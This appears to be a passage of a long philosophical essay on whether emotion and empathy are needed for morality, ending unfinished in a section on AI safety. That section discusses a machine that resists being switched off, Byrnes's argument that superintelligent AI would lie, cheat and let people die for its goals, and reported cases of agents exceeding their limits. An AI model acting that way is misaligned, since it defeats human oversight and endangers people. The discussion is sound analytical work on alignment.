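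### Learning morality without feeling

Adults with vmPFC damage still condemn selfish harm, which suggests that people can keep much of their moral knowledge after their emotional responses weaken. But they may have needed those responses to acquire it. A child who gets upset when she hits her brother and he cries has a reason to remember not to do it again. Without that distress, she would have to rely on her parents telling her that hitting is wrong.

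People who suffered the same injury very early in life provide the closest thing to a test. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to this part of the brain can disrupt moral development, and that early damage can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that is hard to correct. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old. Like Elliot, they had normal intelligence and made disastrous choices, but unlike him they also reasoned poorly about moral problems, as if they had never learned the rules. In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that patients injured in childhood were more willing than others to endorse harming people for their own benefit, which patients injured as adults almost never do.

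This is some of the best evidence that emotion contributes to moral judgement itself. It supports the claim about learning more than the claim that each judgement requires a feeling at the time. But there are very few patients, and an injury in infancy can affect far more than emotion. A child who can't learn from punishment, or who exhausts every adult who tries to teach her, might grow up without understanding why other people's interests matter.

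## Whether empathy is a reliable guide

Being upset by other children's crying may help a child learn that hitting is wrong, but an adult who lets the same feeling decide whom to help can make bad mistakes. Suppose a care home has one free room. The manager has spent an hour listening to a woman describe how frightened her father is, and now feels frightened for him too. Another applicant needs the room more, but the manager has only seen his form. If the manager goes by whose distress she feels, she will give the room to the father. *Paradoxes of person‐centred care* (Summer Meranius, Holmström and colleagues, 2020) lists this kind of unfairness among the possible drawbacks of care that focuses on the individual patient.

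The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks empathy often misleads people. In a 2014 essay and a 2016 book, both called *Against Empathy*, he argues that people empathise more readily with those who are attractive or similar to them, and that empathy makes them focus on particular individuals regardless of how many people are affected. Prinz (2011) had already made a similar case in a paper also called *Against Empathy*.

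Bloom and Prinz both argue against affective empathy, but neither recommends indifference. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* reports that Bloom wants people to rely on compassion, which he describes as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others". He doesn't think reason can replace this concern. Compassion makes a person want to help, and she uses reason to work out how. Prinz, who holds that moral judgements are themselves feelings, would rather people relied on concern, anger at injustice and guilt. Both would therefore object to a perfect reasoner who cared about nobody.

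Empathy might help people decide what to do, make them care, or show them what someone else is going through. It could fail at one of these and still be good at another. For example, it might help people understand someone's situation even if they shouldn't rely on it to decide what to do.

### Feeling more for some people than others

Prinz cites a brain-imaging study in which white participants responded more to the pain of other white people than to that of Chinese people, while Chinese participants did the reverse. *Not By Empathy Alone*, a set of extracts from another of his papers, describes mock trials in which jurors recommended harsher sentences if the victim showed sadness and lighter ones if the defendant did.

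Jurors who favour victims who show more emotion are making a mistake, because a victim who keeps a straight face may have suffered just as much. Other kinds of favouritism are easier to defend. Prinz contrasts Americans' response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed 1,836 people, with their lack of interest in an earthquake in Java the following year that killed 5,782. But many people think a country owes more to its own citizens. According to Prospect, Bloom also thinks some partiality is justified. Even then, the justification has to be something like citizenship or parenthood, not just feeling more for some people than for others.

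Empathy's insensitivity to numbers is harder to excuse. Prinz mentions evidence that people feel less for two identified victims than for one. Suppose a donor's feeling for Anna alone has a strength of 10, and her feeling for Anna and Ben together has a strength of 9. If she gave £1 for each unit of feeling, she would give £10 to save Anna but only £9 to save both children, even though she presumably doesn't dislike Ben.

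### Moving one child up the list

In the best-known experiment on empathy and fairness, reported in *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Daniel Batson and colleagues, 1995), participants learned about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. They could move her ahead of other children who had a stronger claim to be treated first. The researchers told some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. Of those told to stay objective, 33 per cent moved her up the list, compared with 73 per cent of those told to imagine her feelings.

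In another experiment in the same paper, participants assigned tasks to two workers. Those who had empathised with one worker were more likely to favour that person. Yet the participants who did so agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy apparently influenced their choice without changing their view of what was fair.

Empathy can also affect the judgement itself. *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims’ evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* describes an experiment in which 27 people judged a 90–10 split of resources. They thought the split fairer, and felt less outrage, when the researchers had led them to empathise with the person responsible, though most still thought it unfair.

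These experiments cause a problem for Bloom and Prinz, because what Batson called empathy was closer to compassion. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson defines empathic concern as emotion felt *for* someone in need, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. Prinz (2011), in *Is empathy necessary for morality*, remarks that "concern" might be a better name for it, but he also wants concern to replace empathy. If participants moved Sheri up the list because they felt compassion for her, then compassion led them to act unfairly.

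Some of Batson's participants may also have shared her feelings, and the experiment can't separate the effect of shared feelings from that of compassion. But it gives no reason to think a compassionate care home manager would be fairer than an empathetic one. Prinz says that similarity and distance don't limit concern in the way they limit empathy, but he admits he doesn't develop the case. Bloom is in a better position because he defends compassion only when reason directs it, so he can say that the participants had the compassion but ignored the reasoning.

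### One child or millions

In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and people who read both gave $1.43. This is an example of the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to a particular person than to an anonymous group.

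The researchers also tried telling people about the effect before they donated. This made people more even-handed, but only by reducing donations to an identified hungry child. Donations to anonymous victims did not increase. Encouraging people to think analytically had a similar result.

The effect may not be real, or may not take this form. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated two of these studies with about 1,000 people and found practically no difference between donations to a named child and to a group. Some of the discrepancy might be because their participants made hypothetical donations, while the original participants gave real money. But Maier and colleagues also found signs that journals had been more willing to publish positive results, and a 2016 analysis of earlier experiments had already found an average correlation of only 0.05.

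Prospect describes an experiment from Bloom's book in which people could share $10 with an anonymous stranger. Those who drew the stranger's number before choosing an amount gave 60 per cent more than those who drew it afterwards. The reviewer thinks the number made people empathise more, but it isn't clear that empathy explains the effect. A number doesn't reveal what anyone is feeling, and drawing one may instead have made the donors feel responsible for a particular person.

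Critics of empathy should therefore put little weight on this effect. Equal donations to Rokia and to the millions also would not show that people ignore numbers. Five dollars buys the same amount of food either way, so a sensible donor might give the same to both. A fairer test would vary how many people the donation could save.

### Empathy for victims and cruelty to others

Bloom also blames empathy for some of the world's violence. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he rejects the idea that violence comes from a lack of empathy, and says that when other people think of empathy and kindness, "I think about war". Someone who feels a victim's pain may want to hurt whoever caused it. Adam Smith made the same connection in writing about sympathetic resentment.

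Empathy can make people attack someone who has done nothing wrong. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, recalls a 17-month-old boy who saw another child get an injection and hit the doctor. The boy responded to the child's pain but didn't understand what the doctor was doing. Adults can make a similar mistake about policies. Willie Horton, a murderer on temporary release from prison in Massachusetts, raped a woman, and the story damaged Governor Michael Dukakis's 1988 presidential campaign. According to Prospect, the release programme had saved lives overall by reducing reoffending, but nobody knew who had been saved, so people couldn't feel for them as they could for Horton's victim.

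This is a good objection to deciding penal policy by empathy, but it doesn't show that people with less empathy are gentler. *When empathy leads to aggression* (Camara et al., 2025) reports that people with more callous and unemotional traits had less concern for victims and were more inclined towards harsh punishment. The experiment with the 90–10 split suggests that empathy for the offender can also make people more lenient. A judge might be too harsh if she empathised only with victims, or too lenient if she empathised only with defendants, so she shouldn't pass sentence according to what she feels.

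### Training empathy and training compassion

Compassion might be a better source of concern than affective empathy, even if it can be just as partial. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues (2014) compared the two in *Differential Pattern of Functional Brain Plasticity After Compassion and Empathy Training*. They trained a group of people first to share the feelings of others who were suffering, and then to respond with warmth and goodwill. A control group practised memorising things instead. The researchers recorded the participants' feelings and brain activity as they watched videos of people in distress.

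After the empathy training, the videos made people feel worse, which did not happen after memory training. The compassion training reversed this effect and also increased people's positive feelings, although they were still watching people suffer. Empathy and compassion training increased activity in separate brain networks.

This is a good reason for a nurse who sees people in pain every day to prefer compassion, since personal distress can make people turn away. But everyone who learned compassion had learned empathy first, so the study can't show what compassion training would have done alone. It also measured how people felt, not whether they helped. A 2011 study by the same researchers found that people helped others more in a computer game after compassion training than after memory training, but it didn't compare compassion training with empathy training.

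Compassion has limits too. Hongbo Yu, a psychologist quoted in UChicago News' *Does everyone deserve compassion?*, warns that people can misuse it, deliberately or not.

Prinz also criticises empathy as a motive, citing an analysis in which it was only weakly related to helping, and only when helping required little sacrifice. Later experiments have had mixed results. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* reports that people encouraged to empathise with someone they had seen suffering gave that person over 70 per cent of their money. But in *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity*, a common perspective-taking exercise did not make players more generous. Perhaps imagining someone's point of view makes little difference unless that person is visibly in need.

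### Can people correct their empathy?

Several philosophers and psychologists accept that empathy is biased but think people can counteract the bias. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, argue that empathy involves imagining what others feel, which people can do deliberately. The care home manager could put down the father's file and imagine the other applicant's life. The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues in *The War for Kindness* (2019) that empathy is a skill people can improve. In experiments he published with Karina Schumann and Carol Dweck in 2014, people who believed this tried harder to empathise when it was difficult, for example with someone whose political views they opposed.

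Kauppinen gives a more detailed account, based on Hume and Smith. He is interested mainly in how people judge others' conduct, and in shared resentment more than shared pain. On his view, people can regulate empathy like this:

1. They turn their attention to how an action looks to each person it affects, including people they would normally ignore.
2. They set aside their own interests and loyalties, and ask how an impartial but sympathetic onlooker would react.
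3. They form general rules from their reactions to simple cases.
4. They apply those rules to cases with too many people to imagine.

He illustrates the difference with two killings. One soldier shoots an innocent family in person, and another kills a similar family from far away with a drone. The philosopher Michael Slote thinks that people have a stronger obligation not to kill face to face, because doing so shows a greater lack of empathy. Kauppinen answers that someone who takes the families' point of view will be just as angry with the drone operator. This seems right, and it shows that empathising with more of the people involved can correct a mistake caused by empathising with too few.

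The evidence that people can regulate empathy in this way is weaker. Kauppinen relies on an experiment in which Israelis saw a presentation designed to make them angry with Palestinians. The researchers asked some of them to respond like scientists, in a cold and detached way. These participants felt less anger and were more willing to support conciliatory policies. In a second experiment, a similar effect lasted five months. But cold detachment seems closer to what Prinz recommends than to sympathy for both sides, and Kauppinen admits that it probably reduced anger on behalf of Israelis more than it increased empathy for Palestinians.

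Even if people can regulate their empathy, that would not show that empathy alone is a reliable guide. To correct her empathy, the manager must already have some rule in mind, such as that the two applicants count equally or that greater need comes first. She can't get this rule just from how strongly she feels, because those feelings are what she is trying to correct. Kauppinen would say that the rule came from earlier, impartial empathy. That may be true, but when the manager decides who gets the room, she should follow the rule. The critics are therefore right that empathy should not settle such decisions, even if people would never have found good rules without it.

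### What empathy can reveal

Prinz accepts that empathy sometimes reveals harms people would otherwise miss. For example, someone may realise that a remark was cruel only when she sees her friend's face and feels his hurt. Prinz adds that she could also learn this if her friend told her.

If the father with dementia refuses to go into the dining room, he may not be able to tell anyone why. A nurse might imagine entering a noisy room full of strangers and guess that he is frightened, even if his chart describes him only as uncooperative. An adviser who feels nothing could make the same guess by modelling the father's mind well enough, but people often understand each other by imagining themselves in the same position.

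Imagination can also mislead them. Kauppinen distinguishes imagining myself in your situation from imagining being you in it. Someone who is easily hurt may wrongly assume that an insult has wounded a friend who barely noticed it. Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, in 25 experiments published in 2018, found no good evidence that telling people to take someone's perspective made them better at judging what that person thought or felt. Asking the person did help. The nurse should therefore check her guess about the dining room, perhaps by taking the father in when it is quiet.

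The critics' point about numbers matters much less here. A doctor who understands how frightening it is to be unable to breathe can take into account the fear of a thousand patients without feeling a thousand times worse. Similarity is a bigger problem, because people are more likely to misunderstand those who are unlike them and may not try to imagine their lives at all.

### When reasoning misleads

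Bloom's advice to rely more on reason assumes that people will reason well. In another of Kauppinen's examples, a rich man brushes past a beggar and later argues that refusing to pity the poor teaches them self-reliance, a position that also saves him money. The Claremont Review of Books raises a similar worry from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that people develop reason together with a habit of comparing themselves with others, and that this habit makes them prefer themselves.

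Being good at reasoning doesn't always prevent this. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Dan Kahan and colleagues asked Americans to interpret a table of results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers were more likely to get the right answer. When the same figures were about gun control, the people who were better with numbers were more divided along political lines than the others. They seem to have checked the figures more carefully when they disliked the obvious answer.

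These are failures to reason well, so they don't count against a perfect reasoner, but they do count against telling people to ignore their feelings and trust their arguments. If the rich man had felt something for the beggar, he might at least have wondered whether self-reliance was his real reason.

People who make large sacrifices to help strangers seem to use both empathy and reasoning. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026) studied 119 effective altruists, who use evidence to decide where their donations will do the most good, and 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger. The effective altruists reported giving an average of 15.6 per cent of their income to charity and the organ donors 10.5 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent in a group of 176 ordinary people.

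The effective altruists tended to be better at reasoning, and the organ donors, who had given a kidney to a stranger, tended to have more empathy. But each ability independently predicted more impartial and more effective helping, and people with both were often the most willing to help this way. The study can't show that empathy made anyone impartial, since people who already care about strangers may practise empathising with them. Still, the donors had more empathy than everyone else, which we wouldn't expect if empathy always made people favour those close to them.

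## Whether a purely rational character would be worth having

A transplanted kidney works just as well if the donor felt nothing for the stranger who received it. But people want more from each other than practical help. Suppose the daughter leaves her father in the care home he knows and visits him every Sunday. She notices when his room is cold, gets the staff to correct his medication, and holds his hand because it calms him. She always does the right thing but feels nothing. Her father has everything he needs from her, yet many people would think something was missing.

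### The Stoic sage and the good-tempered man

The Stoics would have found less to criticise in a purely rational character than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* explains that they thought emotions like fear and envy either were false judgements or arose from them. The sage, their ideal of a morally and intellectually perfect person, would therefore be free of these emotions.

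This follows from the Stoic theory of value, which holds that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. Health, money and even the survival of one's family are "indifferents". The sage may prefer to have them and work to keep them, but her life is no worse without them. Someone who grieves for her father judges that his death is bad. The Stoics think this judgment is false, so they consider her grief a mistake.

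The sage still has some "good feelings". Joy at real goods replaces ordinary pleasure, wishing for them replaces desire, and caution about real evils replaces fear. Her wishes include goodwill and affection towards other people. Nothing replaces distress, and Reed argues in *The objects of Stoic εὐπάθειαι* that the theory can accommodate this gap only if good feelings are exclusively about virtue and vice. A sage has no vices, so she has nothing to be distressed about. The Stoic teacher Epictetus told his students to sympathise in words with a grieving man, and even groan with him if necessary, but to take care not to groan inwardly.

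It is hard to believe that a frightened old man is suffering nothing bad. The Stoics could say that his comfort is still worth preferring, which gives his daughter enough reason to help him. But if his comfort is worth preferring, it is not obvious why she would be wrong to feel some regret when he loses it.

Aristotle thought that virtue required feelings such as fear, anger and pity. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people can feel these too much or too little, and that virtue involves feeling them at the right times, about the right things, towards the right people and in the right way. The right amount may be a lot, since some things deserve great anger. He thought that a man who is never angry when he should be is a fool, and that putting up with insults to one's friends is slavish.

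Aristotle also distinguishes the virtuous person from the self-controlled person, who acts well but has to overcome a desire to do otherwise. The daughter has nothing to overcome, because she has no wish to stay at home on Sundays. But Aristotle says nobody would call a man generous who took no pleasure in generous acts, and he would presumably deny that she is kind for the same reason.

### When an emotion fits

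Aristotle's view assumes that an ordinary emotion can be correct, which the Stoics denied. Philosophers now often discuss this in terms of fit. An emotion fits its object if the object is the way the emotion presents it, so fear fits what is dangerous and grief fits a loss. An emotion can also be the right kind but the wrong intensity, as when someone cries for a week over a lost umbrella.

An emotion can fit its object even if it would be better not to have it. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson imagine a rich and generous friend who will stop sharing his wealth if he suspects you envy it. This gives you a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions less enviable. Similarly, a cruel joke may be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh.

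If emotions can fit a situation or fail to fit it, feeling isn't simply the opposite of reason. Hume's claim that passions represent nothing would be false, and substantive rationality might require some feelings. Someone who sees a lost, terrified child and feels nothing passes Yudkowsky's test, but a critic who accepts that emotions can fit can say that this person's response doesn't match what they know.

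That criticism needs the further premise that a fitting emotion is required, when it may only be allowed. Nobody has to laugh at every funny joke, and nobody could grieve for all of the more than 100,000 people who die every day. Grief also fades, although the loss remains as great. Most people don't think a widow makes a mistake by recovering, so something besides fit must determine how much she ought to feel, and for how long.

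The idea of fit therefore gives good grounds for rejecting the Stoic claim that grief is always an error, but weaker grounds for calling an unfeeling person irrational. Calling her irrational is most plausible when the loss is close to her. A daughter who watched her father's terror for months without distress seems to have missed something in a way that a reader unmoved by a stranger's death does not.

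### Kant's philanthropist

Kant was more interested in whether a feeling gave an action moral worth than in whether the feeling was correct. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he describes people who help others because they enjoy making them happy. He thinks their kindness deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth. He then imagines that grief has extinguished the sympathy of one of these people. The man can still help others, and he "tears himself out of this deadly insensibility" and does so solely because it is his duty. Kant thinks the man's help has moral worth only when he acts for this reason. The same is true of a man who helps from duty but is cold by temperament, perhaps because he bears his own troubles patiently and expects other people to do the same.

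Kant's reason is that sympathy leads people to do the right thing only when circumstances happen to favour it. In *Sages, Sympathy, and Suffering in Kant's Theory of Friendship*, Vilhauer mentions Barbara Herman's example of a sympathetic onlooker who sees a thief struggling with his loot and helps him carry it. Sympathy also misled the people who moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list, though their mistake was less absurd.

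The complaint that Kant makes coldness a virtue, which readers have repeated since his contemporary Friedrich Schiller, is a caricature even of the *Groundwork*. Kant used a man without sympathy as his example partly because it is hard to tell whether someone acts from duty when he also wants to do what duty requires. He thought that a cool head makes a villain more dangerous and more abominable. He also allowed that the dutiful person has one feeling, respect for the moral law, although he held that reason produces it.

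The caricature also omits Kant's later *Doctrine of Virtue*, part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). There he says people have an indirect duty to cultivate their compassionate feelings, so they should seek out the places where the poor live and not avoid sickrooms or debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings.

The duty to cultivate sympathetic feelings is indirect because people can't produce feelings at will. In *Active Sympathetic Participation*, Fahmy (2009) explains that Kant denies anyone has a duty to *have* sympathetic sadness or joy. The direct duty is to take an active part in what happens to other people, and cultivated feelings are a means to this. She suggests that cultivating them involves noticing when envy or resentment stops us from feeling anything, and when we shouldn't go along with what we feel. For example, a clever lawyer might make a jury sympathise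 with a drunk driver.

Kant doesn't fully explain why duty needs this help. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, suggest that sympathetic feelings draw people's attention to what others need. On this view, the unfeeling daughter might manage without sympathy if she were observant enough. But they also grant that someone without these feelings seems to lack more than a useful tool.

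Kant's defenders have more trouble with a passage about a friend whom nobody can help. The Stoic sage tries to rescue his friend, fails, and says "what is it to me?" Kant calls this a sublime way of thinking. He argues that if I let myself catch my friend's pain when I can do nothing about it, two people suffer instead of one, and there can't be a duty to increase suffering in the world.

According to Vilhauer, Marcia Baron concluded in 1995 that Kant needed correcting here, because suffering with a friend has value even when it does no good. Lara Denis replied that Kant wanted the sage to avoid only "affects", feelings too strong for reason to control, and that a sage could still feel moderate sorrow. Vilhauer goes further and argues that nobody can adopt a friend's personal aims as her own without sympathy. Suppose the father longs to go back to a house the family sold years ago. If the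 daughter shared this aim, and didn't just note that he had it, it would pain her that he can never go home.

If Vilhauer is right, even Kant's sage would feel some sorrow. This view of friendship is attractive but hard to reconcile with Kant's argument about two people suffering instead of one, because that argument applies to moderate sorrow as well as overwhelming grief.

### A visit from duty

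Michael Stocker thought that acting from duty could make an action worse. In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976), he argues that we should be able to value what motivates us and be motivated by what we value, and that modern ethical theories make this impossible. By "schizophrenia" he means a split between a person's motives and her reasons, not the illness.

His best-known example also appears in the French version of the essay, *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines* (2008). You are in hospital, bored and restless after a long illness, when Smith visits you again. He has crossed the city to cheer you up. You tell him what a good friend he is, and he protests that he always tries to do his duty. At first you think he is being modest, but as you talk, you realise he means it literally. He may have come because he knows no one who needs cheering up more or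 would be easier to cheer up, and not because he likes you.

Stocker thinks Smith's visit lacks moral worth, which is nearly the opposite of what Kant said about the philanthropist. The visit would be no better if Smith were a utilitarian who came to increase the total amount of pleasure. You would matter to him only as a place where pleasure could occur, and he ought to leave if the man in the next bed were easier to cheer up. The daughter's father could make the same complaint. If she comes because visiting is the best use of her Sunday afternoons, she should spend them with another resident as soon as that would do more good.

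Bernard Williams made a related point in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976). A man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. A moral theorist might reassure him that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams says that a man who needed this reassurance would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife.

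Both examples are more about people's reasons than their feelings. Smith might feel sorry for every patient on the ward, and you would still be disappointed to learn why he came. An unfeeling daughter could visit for the reason Williams wants, that this is her father, and she would then have something like a commitment in Sen's sense. To show that she must also feel something, Stocker or Williams would need to add that nobody can care about a particular person without any feeling. This is probably true of human beings, but neither example shows it.

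### Keeping duty in the background

Defenders of Kant and utilitarianism have given similar replies. In *Kantian Ethics Almost without Apology* (1995), Baron argues that duty can work as a secondary motive, which sets limits on what a person does for other reasons. A better friend than Smith visits you in the hospital because he misses you. He would have stayed away if he had promised to look after a sick child that afternoon, and he would have come even if he had been in a bad mood. His sense of duty explains both facts, but he doesn't have to think about it while talking to you.

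Stocker allows duty a smaller role. In a family that gets on well, he says, people help each other out of love, and duty can ensure a minimum of help when love weakens. He adds that the more often someone acts towards a relative from duty instead of love, the less she loves that relative. Baron can agree with much of this, because a secondary motive can be present without being what moves the person to act.

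Peter Railton defends impartial reasoning in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He describes a husband, John, who says he looks after his wife so well because he knows her needs better than anyone else and so is well placed to help. She could reasonably be hurt by this. Another husband, Juan, says he does things for his wife because he loves her. When a friend presses him, he adds that the world is better if people can have relationships like theirs. Juan doesn't usually ask what would be best for everyone, but he would change how he lived if he came to believe it was morally indefensible.

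Stocker had anticipated such replies. He thought that once people believe love needs further justification, they can go on loving only through something like self-deception. This seems exaggerated, since a woman can believe that sleep is good for her health and still go to bed because she is tired, and Juan can believe that marriages like his make the world better and still be thinking only of his wife. Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, also argues that the split between motives and reasons need not be as disruptive as its name suggests.

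Juan's love can have a condition of this sort without being a sham, though some people may dislike the idea, because most people want some limit on what they would do for a husband or wife. For example, they wouldn't want to help hide a murder.

These replies defend duty and impartial reason, but they don't do much to defend the purely rational agent. Baron's friend misses the patient and Juan loves his wife, so each is moved by affection and uses duty or impartial reason as a check. An agent without affection would have to rely on its sense of duty for the motive as well as the check, which would put it in much the same position as Smith.

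### Resentment and gratitude

If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but you will usually resent them only if they meant it. P. F. Strawson, who uses this example in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), calls resentment a reactive attitude, along with gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and some kinds of love. These attitudes are responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show each other.

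Strawson contrasts the reactive attitudes with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We often take this attitude towards people who are severely mentally ill, and to some extent towards small children. We can also take it towards anyone for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of being involved with them. It can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love. But Strawson says that if your attitude to a man is wholly objective, you may fight him but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

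Stocker uses an example to show what is wrong with being treated with this attitude. A patient confined to a psychiatric hospital asks when he can leave, and the psychiatrist says "very soon". The patient then learns that this doctor tells people whatever he thinks it would be good for them to hear. The patient may be able to work out what the doctor believes by studying his medical theories, but the two of them aren't really having a conversation.

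Strawson was answering philosophers who thought we should give up resentment and gratitude if earlier causes determine everything we do. He doubted that human beings could adopt a wholly objective attitude for long, because it would mean giving up ordinary relationships and living in isolation. He added that if we could choose whether to adopt it, it would be rational to decide by asking what human life would gain and lose.

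A purely rational character might be unable to forgive. On a common view, forgiving someone means giving up resentment, and a person who can't resent anyone has none to give up. Suppose a purely rational woman's oldest friend forgets her wedding and later apologises. The woman doesn't mind and never did. Her friend may be relieved at first, but may then wonder whether it would have mattered if she had never called again.

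But an unfeeling agent could tell people the truth, listen to their arguments, keep its promises, and stop trusting those who broke theirs, rather than treat them as things to be managed. That would be closer to Kant's respect for persons than to the behaviour of Stocker's psychiatrist. Strawson's argument therefore gives human beings good reason to think that they would lose friendship as they know it, but it doesn't rule out that other agents, such as two sages who felt only goodwill, could have something worthwhile in its place.

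### A planet of sages

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks a world of people with compassion but no empathy or anger would be a lesser one, even if they treated each other well. He was responding to Bloom's case for rational compassion and to the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who recommends eliminating anger. Schwitzgebel asks what you would hope to find on a planet too far away for us ever to contact. It might be bare rock, have only microbes, or be home to intelligent creatures who lie unconscious while machines keep them happy. He would hope for a complicated society with art, sport, science, love, hatred and great failures. He thinks much of what makes life rich would be missing if everyone there were a serene Stoic or Buddhist sage.

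Schwitzgebel admits that he doesn't know how to argue for this and can only invite people to consider whether they agree. The thought experiment helps separate the value of these emotions from their usefulness to us, since nothing that happens on the planet can affect us. But it also lets us enjoy the idea of other people's hatreds and failures without having to live with them, as we enjoy a tragedy at the theatre. A parent on that planet whose child had died in a feud might well prefer the sages. Schwitzgebel accepts that an emotion's harm can outweigh its value. A world without anger might also have other emotions that make it just as rich, and on his view it would then be no worse.

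His claim is mainly about whole worlds, and he leaves open whether a single life without anger or empathy would be flat. He thinks such a life could add to the variety of human characters where few people achieve it. He can therefore object to advising everyone to become a sage and still be glad that a few people do.

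## Whether a powerful AI needs social feelings to be safe

Other people can usually limit the harm an unfeeling person does by refusing to deal with him, firing him or sending him to prison, and he may behave well because he knows this. People might be unable to restrain or deter an AI system that was far more capable than they were, so their safety would depend much more on what the system was trying to do. Some researchers think such a system would be safe only if it cared about people in something like the way people care about each other. Others think a well-designed system could be safe without this.

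### Machines that maximise an objective

AI researchers have often designed machines as rational agents that maximise the expected value of an objective their designers specify. A route planner, for example, might minimise travel time.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls building machines to pursue objectives that people give them the "standard model" of AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argues that this is a mistake because people can't state their objectives completely and correctly. He compares them to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Suppose a care home gives a machine the objective of reducing falls. The machine could succeed by keeping the residents in bed if nobody had told it that they should be able to walk about. A more capable machine would be worse, since it would find more methods that nobody had forbidden.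 It would also have a reason to stop the staff from switching it off, because residents might fall once it was off.

Russell's remedy is to build a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. Suppose the machine estimates a 70 per cent chance that a new bedtime routine would benefit the residents by 10 units and a 30 per cent chance that it would harm them by 20. Going ahead has an average benefit of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the staff know what the residents want and can veto the plan, the average benefit rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the machine does better if it lets the staff stop it.

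This machine would be cautious without feeling anything, but only while it was unsure and thought that the staff knew better. If it became certain that the routine was good, it would gain nothing by allowing a veto. Its designers would also have to give it the aim of satisfying human preferences.

### Byrnes's argument for ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to give a very powerful machine an aim like that. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which he published in February 2026 as a conversation with an imaginary optimist, he discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He expects it to lie, cheat and let people die whenever this serves its goals, unless someone invents a way to prevent it. His argument is roughly as follows:

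1. An AI that could run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences would not be choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. In practice there are only two explanations. Either it searches for actions that will bring about the results it is after, or it has learned to imitate skilled people.
3. Search is ruthless unless designers make it otherwise, because it looks for whatever will achieve the objective. Nobody yet knows how to make it otherwise.
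4. Imitation is not ruthless by default, because most of the people it copies are not ruthless. But it can't take an AI far beyond what people already know.
5. A superintelligence would have to go far beyond what people already know, so it would rely on search and be ruthless by default.

Byrnes is happy for machines to use ruthless search to play chess or design chips, but he worries about what it does to objectives that sound harmless. "It's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying", and a machine meant to make someone happy may drug them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. He expects the robot to learn to be noticed following rules, but not to take pride in following them.

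Humans look like a counterexample to the third premise, since they search for ways to get what they want and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts, so they aren't examples of search alone. That is fair, but it means search and concern for others can exist in the same mind, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis. The third premise is therefore mostly a claim that engineers don't yet know how to build an AI with both.

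The fourth premise is more controversial. Large language models first learn to predict text that people have written, and Byrnes thinks nearly all their abilities come from this. A reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of their training. The conclusion doesn't depend on which of them is right about today's models. Byrnes thinks any method that took language models far beyond human knowledge would be a form of search.

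### Whether a good character would last

Other readers thought a model might keep the decent habits it had picked up from people even after it began to learn for itself. One of them pointed out that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. A model might do the same if its developers gave it a good character early and kept training that character as it learned. This reader thought it more than 50 per cent likely that the result would be "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence.

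Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which someone seals millions of language models in a box with a simulated world to live in, then opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He asked whether the models could have invented new sciences in that time, as people have done since the Stone Age. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their mistakes would pile up. Byrnes thinks they would have to judge ideas by what worked, so this test would act as an objective. As the models kept learning from it, what they had absorbed from people would be "diluted away".

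If the models learned as much in each century as they had originally learned from people, only 1 per cent of what they had learned after 99 centuries would have come from us. But early learning can have far more influence than its share suggests. A woman of eighty may have spent only a twentieth of her life learning to talk, yet she still thinks in her first language. The reader who hoped for nice AIs suggested that the models could also check each new idea against their existing character. That might work, but if their character had already changed slightly, they would approve of slightly different ideas, and nobody outside the box would be there to notice.

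Neither Byrnes nor his critics have shown whether dilution can be prevented. In 2026, developers reported several incidents in which AI agents went beyond the limits set for them, so learning from human text does not reliably produce restraint even in today's systems.

### Sympathy without respect

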